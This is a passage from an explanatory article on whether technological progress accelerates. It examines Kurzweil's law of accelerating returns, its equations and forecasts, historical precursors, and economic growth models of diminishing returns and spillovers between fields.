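# Accelerating returns in technology: whether faster research in one field compounds across all of them

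## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Accelerating returns is the claim that technological progress makes further progress faster, so that the rate of progress keeps rising. The best-known version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001). The idea is more than a century old, however, and economists, historians of science and AI researchers still argue over it.

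The reasoning begins with computers, electronics and networks, which are tools of research as well as products of it. A faster computer lets a chemist try out more molecules in simulation and lets an astronomer sort more images. Suppose such tools speed up every field, and some of those fields then improve the tools: materials science gives better chips, mathematics gives better algorithms. Technological progress as a whole might then grow the way a savings account does, earning interest on its earlier interest. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

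1. Computing and communication improve exponentially.
2. They speed up research in other fields.
3. Faster research yields proportionally faster progress.
4. That progress feeds back into the tools of research.
5. The sum over all fields is one exponential curve, or something steeper.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, supports only the first. A sceptic can accept that computers keep getting better and that every laboratory benefits from them, and still doubt that medicine or aviation advances any faster.

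### Four kinds of growth

If a measure of technology starts at 100 and rises by about 3 in its first year, its later level depends on the rule its growth follows.

| Growth | Rule | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 3 every year | 130 | 190 | 250 |
| Exponential | add 3 percent every year | 134 | 243 | 438 |
| Superexponential | add 3 percent, then 3.1 percent, then 3.2 percent, and so on | 140 | 369 | about 1,410 |
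| Explosive | growth in percent rises in proportion to the level itself | 143 | 1,000 | infinite since year 33 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls, in this example from 3 percent in the first year to 1.2 percent in the fiftieth. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year, which gives a constant doubling time, here a little over 23 years. Superexponential growth adds a rising percentage, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Explosive growth is the extreme case, in which the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. After ten years all four curves lie between 130 and 143, close enough for measurement error to hide the difference, so researchers need long runs of data to tell them apart.

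Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found few if any writers who think infinite progress is plausible. He argued that an explosive model can still describe real growth well for a while, until something outside the model stops that growth.

The word "accelerating" is ambiguous. On the exponential curve, the yearly gain rises from 3 to almost 13, which in everyday terms means progress is speeding up. Economists call this steady growth because the percentage gain is the same every year. An economy that grew by exactly 2 percent a year forever would therefore confirm the claim of accelerating returns in the everyday sense but refute it in the economists' sense.

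### One-time speed-ups and compounding

A field that starts at a level of 100 and advances 3 points a year reaches 250 after fifty years. If a new instrument doubles the speed of its research at the start, the field advances 6 points a year and reaches 400, but its growth is still linear. If the speed then doubles again every ten years, the field reaches 1,960 and is still accelerating. A one-time speedup has a similarly limited effect on a field that already grows exponentially. Raising its growth rate from 3 to 6 percent a year takes it to about 1,842 after fifty years instead of 438, but its doubling time is constant again after the change.

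The dispute over accelerating returns is about whether research keeps getting faster, since many inventions have given it a one-time boost. Compounding requires repeated boosts, and their proposed source is a feedback loop, in which an output, such as better computers, helps produce more of itself.

A feedback loop can exist without producing sustained growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. As the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod step by step, the neutron level rose each time and then levelled off, because *k* was still below one. When *k* reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

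The same arithmetic applies to any loop. Suppose a better computer speeds up chip design, and the faster design work improves the next computer by half as much as the original gain. The successive gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2, so the loop gives a one-time speed-up that doubles the first improvement. If *k*, the ratio of each gain to the one before, is 0.9, the total is 10. The total grows without limit only if *k* is 1 or more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same threshold for automated AI research: progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort produces more than enough improvement to double the effort again, and slows if it does not.

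The speed of growth depends on the delay in the feedback as well as its size. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor came late, from the further decay of fission products, and the reaction needed them to keep growing. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, Yudkowsky notes, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In technology, the delays include building a chip factory or running a clinical trial.

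Lasting acceleration doesn't require a feedback loop. If computers improve exponentially for reasons unrelated to progress in other fields, and research everywhere speeds up in proportion, the other fields accelerate for as long as computers keep improving. If that independent improvement stopped, faster research would have to produce better research tools to keep the acceleration going.

### What to measure

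Researchers can test whether computers speed up research by measuring the time and cost of particular steps, such as running a simulation, sequencing a gene or searching the literature. It is less clear whether faster, cheaper steps add up to much. In a conference talk, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (2005) raised the pessimistic possibility that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear improvement in software.

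The step from research to progress needs an equation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of what AI could do to the pace of science, uses this one:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* the number of researchers and α a constant. The exponents express elasticities, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in an input. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth, as the argument for accelerating returns assumes. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises growth by only 41 percent, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, β, measures diminishing returns, or how strongly past progress makes the next proportional gain harder. With the number of researchers held fixed, growth is exponential if β is 0, linear if β is 1, and explosive if β is negative,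 which means old discoveries make new ones easier.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure *A*, because a laboratory that publishes twice as much after buying better tools may not be discovering twice as much. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) discusses what Kapoor and Narayanan call a "production-progress gap", in which publications multiplied by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of disruption and breakthrough leveled off.

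The usual proxy for technology across the whole economy is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, and capital has a weight of one third, the combined input grows by about 1.7 percent. If output grows by 3 percent, TFP growth is the remaining 1.3 percent or so. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, it also includes errors in the other figures.

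In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) turned the idea of an economy-wide take-off into a set of tests. He noted that the economy "does not run on bits alone". Production also requires labour, energy and materials, so the result depends on how easily information can replace them, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, producers shift towards the fast-improving input until it dominates. In one simulation, Nordhaus set it at 1.25, held labour constant and let capital improve by 10 percent a year, and growth rose beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below one, the slow-improving inputs come to dominate, and further gains in computing eventually stop mattering.

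Nordhaus then looked for six signs of a take-off in American data up to about 2015:

- an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one: ambiguous;
- rising productivity growth: absent;
- a rising share of income going to capital: present, weakly;
- capital growing ever faster relative to output: absent;
- a rising share of information capital, such as computers and software, in all capital: present, weakly;
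- hidden gains from computing that show up as faster productivity growth in other industries: absent.

Extrapolating from the two positive signs, he estimated that economic growth would take about a century or more to reach 20 percent a year, his threshold for a "singularity".

Some of these tests bear more directly on accelerating returns than others. Nordhaus modelled information replacing labour in production, which he distinguished from knowledge helping to produce knowledge, so capital's share of income could stay flat while research sped up. Flat productivity growth would be harder to explain away, since a general acceleration of useful technology ought to raise it eventually, whatever the cause. Rising productivity growth would be weaker evidence for accelerating returns because, as Nordhaus warned, it could have other causes.

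Later growth models reach different conclusions about bottlenecks, the slow steps that limit a whole process no matter how fast the other steps become. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) recounts that Aghion and colleagues found that the sectors hardest to improve keep growth bounded, while Davidson and colleagues found that runaway growth remains possible if automation advances fast enough.

### Before Kurzweil

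The American historian Henry Adams made an early attempt to quantify the idea in a 1904 chapter called *A Law of Acceleration*. He estimated that world coal output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He also pointed to the growing number of people "engaged in pursuing force", from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, with far better instruments. Doubling every ten years is ordinary exponential growth. Adams got faster-than-exponential growth by assuming that doubling had taken longer in earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He suggested 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and said the choice mattered little. He expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power.

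Better data came from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*. He counted abstracts of physics papers and found exponential growth between the world wars. Across the cases he studied, the doubling time was ten or eleven years. But the literature on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880 and then grew linearly. Price suspected that the research front had moved on and that the specialty had stopped attracting additional researchers. Science as a whole can therefore keep growing exponentially while individual fields slow down, provided that new fields open. Price assumed that the number of papers was proportional to the number of researchers, so his curves show the effort going into science more directly than the knowledge it produces. In his later book, *Little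 Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, he stressed that this growth was logistic, following an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off.

The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in *Can we survive technology* (Fortune, 1955) that the branches of technology and their underlying sciences were so intertwined that nobody could suppress one dangerous part for long without stopping all progress. Ulam (1958) brought the word "singularity" into the discussion in an obituary, *John von Neumann*. He recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching a singularity, a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

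The statistician I. J. Good attributed the acceleration to machine intelligence rather than to technology in general. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed educating a machine as intelligent as Newton, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed it would happen in 1978. In a note after the essay, the editor objected that some problems might resist even a very good artificial mind for a long time. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity can design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" results.

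In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) made superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the singularity and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had still meant normal progress. Vinge also said the process might fail because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, which would then level off. This would break the step in which better tools are supposed to produce the next tools.

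By 2007, "singularity" covered several different claims, and Sandberg later counted nine. Yudkowsky sorted the main ones that year in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The accelerating change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself. In its strong version, the change also follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that minds smarter than ours would make the future unpredictable. The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligent minds could create smarter ones, which could in turn create minds smarter still.

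Accelerating change could come from ordinary scientists with ever better instruments, without any superhuman machine, and it would span the whole economy. An intelligence explosion could begin in one kind of technology after decades of flat productivity, so weak historical evidence for general acceleration does not rule one out. The strong versions of the two ideas even conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that this AI will not speed up chip design.

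## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In 2001 Kurzweil presented the law as a property of evolution in general, with technology as its latest stage. Each stage produces more capable methods, which help create the next. DNA gave living things a way to record what had worked, and engineers now use one generation of computers to design the next. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of progress rises exponentially, as do the "returns" of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness.

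Spending creates a second feedback loop. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, and Kurzweil argued that this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. He called the result double exponential growth, a kind of superexponential growth in which percentage gains increase over time instead of staying steady as in Moore's law.

### One paradigm after another

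Kurzweil accepted that no single method can improve exponentially forever. He used the word "paradigm" for a method such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, and he expected every paradigm to follow an S-curve that levels off as its potential runs out. He expected a new paradigm to then take over and overall growth to continue.

Kurzweil's evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing the computing speed that $1,000 bought after adjusting for inflation. The machines belonged to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. Because the trend began before integrated circuits, Kurzweil expected it to continue after them. He expected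 Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come next.

The science writer Adam Becker objects in a book chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that nothing guarantees a successor technology will arrive on time, and he gives the history of travel as a counterexample. For thousands of years nobody could reliably go faster than a horse, about 35 miles an hour. Trains passed that speed in the 1830s, and cars, aeroplanes and rockets each took over in turn, as Kurzweil's pattern requires. On 26 May 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour on their return from the Moon, and nobody had gone faster when Becker wrote.

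In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecasting consultant Modis (2012) argued that a chain of S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, which also levels off. By his account, Kurzweil concedes this but places the levelling-off too far in the future to matter in practice. They therefore disagree about where the ceiling lies, which is hard to estimate from the early part of an S-curve. When an S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 percent higher.

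Modis tried to estimate the ceiling using data on US oil production, transistor counts and world population. He estimated that a growth process with a serious effect on society has already covered at least 7 percent of its course, so it can increase at most fourteenfold. For transistors on Intel's processors, he expected at most about an eightfold rise after 2012. The research organisation Epoch AI has since found that Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI chip, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016, and about 37 times the performance per dollar. These figures don't directly refute Modis, who was forecasting a different quantity, but they suggest that a ceiling for one kind of chip is a poor guide to computing as a whole.

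The growth in computing power since 2001 offers little support for Kurzweil's argument that a new paradigm appears when needed, because most of that growth came from an old paradigm with more room for improvement than he thought. Nanotube computers have not arrived, as Becker notes, and the industry still builds integrated circuits out of silicon, increasingly with transistors stacked in layers. Kurzweil did list three-dimensional silicon chips among the candidates for the next paradigm, so he could count the stacking as a partial success.

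### From all technology to information technology

In 2001, Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology", not only computing, although he wrote that information technologies allowed the most precise measurements. His charts showed exponential growth in computer memory, communications and the number of computers on the internet, and he gave DNA sequencing as another example. He expected the Singularity, his name for change so rapid that it ruptures human history, to result from the interplay of many "intertwined technological revolutions". For example, faster computers would sharpen brain scans, and the scans would help engineers design more intelligent machines. By about 2030, miniaturization would also produce robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside.

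Kurzweil kept this scope for some years. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) again derived the law from positive feedback in evolution. In a 2008 Christian Science Monitor piece, *Expect exponential progress*, he called nanotechnology "an information technology" and therefore subject to the law, and predicted solar power cheaper than fossil fuels. He also explained why exponential growth surprises people. Halfway through the Human Genome Project, researchers had collected only 1 percent of the genome, but the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven more doublings would take it past 100 percent.

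*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) defines the law more narrowly. Kurzweil says that "information technologies like computing get exponentially cheaper" because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. This version is easier to defend because it concerns improvement within one group of technologies rather than across the economy.

Kurzweil still holds the broader conclusion, though. In the same book he credits the law with exponential improvement across a very wide range of measures of human well-being, and says that cheaper computing will enable almost all the breakthroughs he describes. He now treats the wider claim as a consequence of the law instead of part of its definition. The narrower definition also risks being circular. If a field counts as an information technology once it starts to improve exponentially, no field can be a counterexample to the law.

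### The equations

In a sidebar to the 2001 essay, Kurzweil turned the first feedback loop into a model with two variables. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. With C1 and C2 as constants, the model is:

V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and the knowledge added each year is proportional to computing power. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = r × W, where r is C1 × C2. This is the equation for compound interest, and its solution is ordinary exponential growth:

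W = W0 × e^(rt)

W0 is the knowledge at the start. If r is 0.35, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years, as long as the equations hold.

To match the shrinking doubling times in his data, Kurzweil added N, the amount spent on computation, and let it grow exponentially at a rate g. The knowledge added each year now depends on all the computing in use, N × V. If N starts at 1, the equation becomes dW/dt = r × e^(gt) × W, and the solution is:

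W = W0 × exp[(r/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

The growth rate starts at r and rises by the same percentage every year, so the quantity grows as a true double exponential, with an exponential inside the exponent.

Kurzweil printed a different formula:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so Kurzweil's printed formula reduces to a constant times e^(ct²), where c combines the other constants. Its growth rate is 2ct, which rises by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage. Suppose growth is 20 percent a year in year 50 and 40 percent in year 100. By year 200, the printed formula gives 80 percent and a true double exponential gives 160 percent. Despite the slip, both curves grow faster than exponentially, but the printed formula is weaker than the one his assumptions imply.

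The result depends on the second equation, which assumes that the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power, with no diminishing returns. Computers a million times faster would add knowledge a million times faster, however much engineers already know. Suppose instead that a hundredfold increase in computing power only made knowledge grow ten times as fast. Without the spending term, knowledge would then grow roughly with the square of time, and its percentage growth would fall towards zero. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, expected such a slowdown from a "complexity brake". Kurzweil gave reasons for thinking that better computers help engineers design computers, but none for the exact proportionality on which the exponential depends.

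Kurzweil called the first equation conservative, arguing that independent innovations multiply each other's effects instead of adding up. If this were literally true, and each new unit of knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, the two equations would produce explosive growth instead. But Kurzweil insisted that growth rates stay finite even at the Singularity.

The spending term in Kurzweil's model fits his own data badly. In the model, the growth rate rises in proportion to N, the amount spent on computation. In the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, so spending would have to grow by only about 1.2 percent a year. Yet he also reported that the money invested in high-technology stock offerings had risen more than a thousandfold in 25 years. Stock offerings are not the same as spending on computation, but the gap is very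 large. Either extra money speeds up progress far less than the model implies, or the work became harder and absorbed most of the extra money.

The equations have no variables for people, factories or any field other than computing, so they omit the "intertwined" revolutions that were supposed to drive the whole process. Even if the model were right, it would only describe a feedback loop within the computer industry.

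### Forecasts for computing

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to his data is a true double exponential, unlike the formula he derived:

log10(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Its doubling time keeps shrinking:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
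| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He projected that this much computing capacity would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, and that the capacity of ten billion brains would cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059.

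Hardware had still not reached Kurzweil's figure for 2023 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at that point bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. For 8-bit arithmetic, $1,000 therefore bought about 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. Google's TPU v6e, the best value among the chips covered, fell short by a factor of about 45. Counting every bit-operation as a full calculation shrinks the two gaps to factors of about 14 and 6, and adjusting for inflation since 2001 nearly halves those. However, Epoch AI uses peak speeds and excludes the price of the rest of the computer, both of which overstate how much computing a dollar buys.

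By the end of 2025, computing had reached the level that Kurzweil's curve gives for between 2017 and 2021, depending on how one counts. This is a good result for a forecast made 25 years ahead across many powers of ten. A forecast of a doubling only every three years after 2000 would have been much further off.

The forecast of acceleration did worse. On Kurzweil's 2001 curve, computing power per dollar should now double every 11 months, but Epoch AI finds a doubling time of 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Three years is a short period, and growth came in spurts as buyers moved to new generations of chips. But Kurzweil's own recent figures also fall below the curve. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which means a doubling every 16 months. The 2001 curve implied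 a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period.

There is still a hint of acceleration in the newer data. Kurzweil puts the gain since 1959 at about 1.6 trillion times, which implies a doubling about every twenty months before 2005, compared with every sixteen months since. That comparison depends heavily on which machines represent 1959 and 2005. Sixteen months is also slower than the yearly doubling he reported around 2000, and he now describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which indicates ordinary exponential growth.

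*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, by contrast, extends Kurzweil's plot to 2023 and concludes that the trend since 1900 has continued essentially unabated. It argues that the doubling times of two to three years in other analyses are a poor guide to the future. All these numbers are compatible with a mild speed-up over more than a century, but not with Kurzweil's specific double exponential of 2001.

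### Forecasts for everything else

Many of Kurzweil's other forecasts are hard to score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that the forecasts have so many loopholes that most "border on the unfalsifiable". But a few in the 2001 essay included numbers, and these are relevant here because they concern fields that computing was supposed to speed up.

In about 2001, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year every year "within ten years", or by about 2011. Becker reports that at a conference in 2024, Kurzweil gave 2029 as the year when this would begin for people who are diligent about their health. The predicted date had moved about 18 years later in the roughly 23 years between the two predictions.

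Kurzweil expected the resolution of brain scans to improve steadily, since the plan to copy the brain's methods depended on it. According to Becker, the best resolution of non-invasive scans of living people was not appreciably better in 2024 than in 2000, although computers had improved enormously. Kurzweil has blamed safety concerns for the slow progress of devices that connect brains to computers. He may well be right, but that would mean a slow step outside computing limited progress.

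In his boldest forecast, Kurzweil argued in 2001 that the boom of the 1990s was not a bubble and that the underlying rate of economic growth would keep doubling about every decade. Starting from the 3.5 percent a year that he attributed to conventional forecasts, growth would reach 7 percent by about 2010 and 14 percent by about 2020. Nordhaus tested for rising productivity growth and found no sign of it.

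### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known number is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". He derived it from the claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per year, then the rate t years later is 2^(t/10), and the total for the century is the area under that curve:

(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

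The same rule gives about 14 years of progress for the whole twentieth century, where Kurzweil wrote 25.

His higher figure for this century may come from crediting each decade with the rate reached at its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. The same method reproduces his statement that a century of progress would take only 25 years, since the first two decades count as 20 and 40 years of progress and the next five years count as another 40. With a smoothly rising rate, it would take 30 years. He also said that the doubling time was itself shrinking, which would push the total above 14,800 years, so the error is not serious.

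However, a rate of progress that doubles every decade has the odd consequence that each decade brings as much progress as all earlier history combined. The 1990s would have to match everything from the first stone tools to 1989. According to *Kurzweil's Law*, a published summary of a talk by Kurzweil (2005), he expects the next 90 years to bring as much change as the last 10,000. Under his rule, that much change would take only ten years. The figure makes sense only if it means 10,000 years of progress at the present rate.

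The historian Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, thinks the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd" because such growth can't be sustained in practice. It is also unclear how to test the reasoning, since a "year of progress" in technology as a whole, unlike computing power, has no unit of measurement. For evidence about technology as a whole, Kurzweil used the dates of major events.

### Charts of milestones

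In Kurzweil's milestone charts, one axis shows how long ago an event happened and the other shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic. The origin of life, the first mammals, the invention of agriculture and the arrival of the computer all fall close to a straight line, and the time between events shrinks towards the present.

Such a line can appear without any acceleration. Suppose people remember one great event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten. The gaps between these events are 900,000 years, 90,000, 9,000 and so on. The points form a straight line that leads to the present, whatever year someone draws the chart.

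Becker suspects that Kurzweil mistook our fading memory of the past for a trend in the past itself. He notes that the biological milestones on Kurzweil's list mostly lead towards humans, as if we were the goal of evolution, and that the technological ones leave out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railroad. Almost nothing on the list comes from outside Europe and Asia.

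Kurzweil answers the charge of cherry-picking by saying that he found the same trend in milestones chosen by fifteen different sources. But Modis, who compiled the collection, has openly acknowledged its weaknesses. Only twelve of the fifteen timelines were independent. One came without dates, which Modis supplied himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" was the only independent timeline that came with dates and ran from the big bang to the twentieth century.

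Modis clustered the 302 events into 28 standard milestones. To turn their dates into amounts of change, he assumed that all milestones are equally important, and he defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone therefore counts as a bigger change the sooner another follows it, so his method shows acceleration whenever events crowd near the present, whatever the cause.

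Modis then fitted two curves to the data, an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve. The exponential describes change per milestone. Because each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, growth in calendar time is explosive, with infinitely many milestones occurring before a fixed date. This curve predicted milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within a year after that. On the S-curve, change had peaked in the 1990s, and the next milestones were due in 2033 and 2078. Modis admitted that the S-curve fitted only a little better, and he relied on the forecasts to choose between the two curves.

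In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the three milestones due by 2018 has appeared, and he takes this as confirmation that no Singularity is coming. Their absence counts against the exponential fit, but Modis also decided what qualified as a milestone. A defender of Kurzweil could count the large language models of the early 2020s as one that arrived a few years late. Modis suggests that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering could be the milestone his S-curve predicts for about 2033, so the same events could support either curve.

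Near the end of the 2012 chapter, Modis played devil's advocate and raised a doubt that undermines both his fits. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. If events lose importance simply by receding into the past, he wrote, that alone would produce the exponential pattern.

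Using fifteen sources does not remove this bias. Their compilers may have worked separately, but nearly all of them looked back from the late twentieth century, so they would share it. A better test would use lists of great events drawn up in 1800 or 1900. If the events on those lists also cluster near the date the list was made, the acceleration comes from the way people remember history.

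## When fields that help one another speed up together

Kurzweil's equations leave out diminishing returns. Economists include them in the ideas production function, the equation from the first section that links research effort to growth. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed the version on which recent models of AI progress build:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

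The left side is the amount of technology added per year, and L is research effort, such as the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A, the level of technology, gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β), which matches the earlier equation except for a constant. Many earlier models in effect set β to zero, which implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this.

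### One field with constant effort

If research effort stays the same, the equation has an exact solution. For a technology that starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate c:

A(t) = (1 + βct)^(1/β)

growth rate at time t = c / (1 + βct)

As β approaches zero, the solution becomes the ordinary exponential e^(ct). The table shows a technology that starts at 100 and initially grows at 3 percent a year, compounded continuously.

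| β | Level after 50 years | Level after 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 177 | 215 | 0.3 percent |
| 1 | 250 | 400 | 0.75 percent |
| 0.2 | 371 | 1,049 | 1.9 percent |
| 0 | 448 | 2,009 | 3 percent |
| −0.2 | 595 | 9,766 | 7.5 percent (infinite in year 167) |
| −1 | infinite since year 33 | – | – |

β measures how the amount of research needed for a 10 percent improvement changes as a field advances. At β = 0, each such improvement takes as much research as the one before. At β = 1 it takes 10 percent more, and at β = 3 it takes 33 percent more. When β is negative, it takes less.

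Feedback alone therefore gives exponential growth only if β is exactly zero. But if β is small, growth can look nearly exponential for a long time. At β = 0.2, the growth rate takes 167 years to fall from 3 percent to 1.5 percent, so even a century of nearly exponential growth would be weak evidence that a field has no diminishing returns.

### Growth from growing effort

Technology can also grow exponentially because research effort does. Suppose the number of researchers rises at a rate n. The growth rate of technology, L^λ × A^(−β), then stays constant only if the rise in L^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). That happens when λn = βg, where g is the growth rate of technology, so:

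g = λn / β

With n at 4 percent a year, λ at 1 and β at 3.1, roughly what economists estimate for the US economy, technology grows by about 1.3 percent a year. Growth settles at a steady rate without β having to take an exact value. If technology grows faster than 1.3 percent, diminishing returns outpace the growth in research effort, and technological growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the extra researchers speed it up.

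This curve looks the same as one produced by self-reinforcing progress. The two would diverge only if the number of researchers stopped growing. In that case, technology would keep growing at 1.3 percent a year if β = 0, but its growth rate would halve within about 25 years if β = 3.1.

This route also needs exponential growth, in this case in the number of people. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that exponential growth is a more natural assumption for people than for ideas, because living things reproduce in proportion to their number. Bacteria that doubled every twenty minutes without limit would match the mass of the Earth in two days. No similar process guarantees that twice as much knowledge yields new knowledge twice as fast. The argument explains why populations can grow exponentially but doesn't show that they will, and Jones also considers cases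 where population growth slows or turns negative.

The same equation covers better tools if they act like extra researchers. Suppose computers make every researcher 10 percent more effective each year, on top of the 4 percent growth in their number. Technology growth then rises from 1.3 percent a year to about 4.5 percent, where it stays. Half of the rise happens in the first 11 years. Exponentially improving computers therefore give another field faster but steady exponential growth, and can make it accelerate indefinitely only if it has no diminishing returns. With β = 3.1, a tool that doubles effective effort just once eventually leaves technology 25 percent higher than it would have been, and growth returns to its old rate.

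American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, and Jones (2021) offers a rough breakdown of where that growth came from:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A rising share of people in research | 0.7 |
| A growing population, and so more researchers | 0.3 |

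Only the last item can continue indefinitely, because years of schooling and the share of a country's people who work in research both have upper limits. Jones assumed some of these numbers rather than measuring them, and he describes the exercise as "back-of-the-envelope". Still, it shows how several temporary gains can together produce nearly exponential growth for half a century or more.

Population growth and technology once formed a feedback loop. More people had more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. The world's population was about 200 million in the year 0, and the next five doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, according to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who wrote the paper, test whether such a loop accelerates by asking if doubling the cumulative input more than doubles the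 output. If it does, and people reinvest a constant share of the output, the next doubling takes less time.

### Two fields

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the Jones equation to a network of fields that help one another. For software, S, and hardware, H, with constant research effort in both, the equations are:

dS/dt = S^(1−βS) × H^φS

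dH/dt = H^(1−βH) × S^φH

βS and βH measure the diminishing returns within software and hardware research, and the exponents φS and φH measure the spillovers between them. If hardware improves by 1 percent, software research becomes φS percent more productive. φH measures the same effect of software on hardware research.

Software's growth rate is S^(−βS) × H^φS. It holds steady or rises if the help from hardware, φS times hardware's growth rate, at least matches the drag from software's own past progress, βS times software's growth rate. Hardware must therefore grow at least βS/φS times as fast as software. By the same reasoning, hardware's growth rate holds up only if hardware grows at most φH/βH times as fast as software. Both conditions can be true at once only if βS/φS is no larger than φH/βH, which means:

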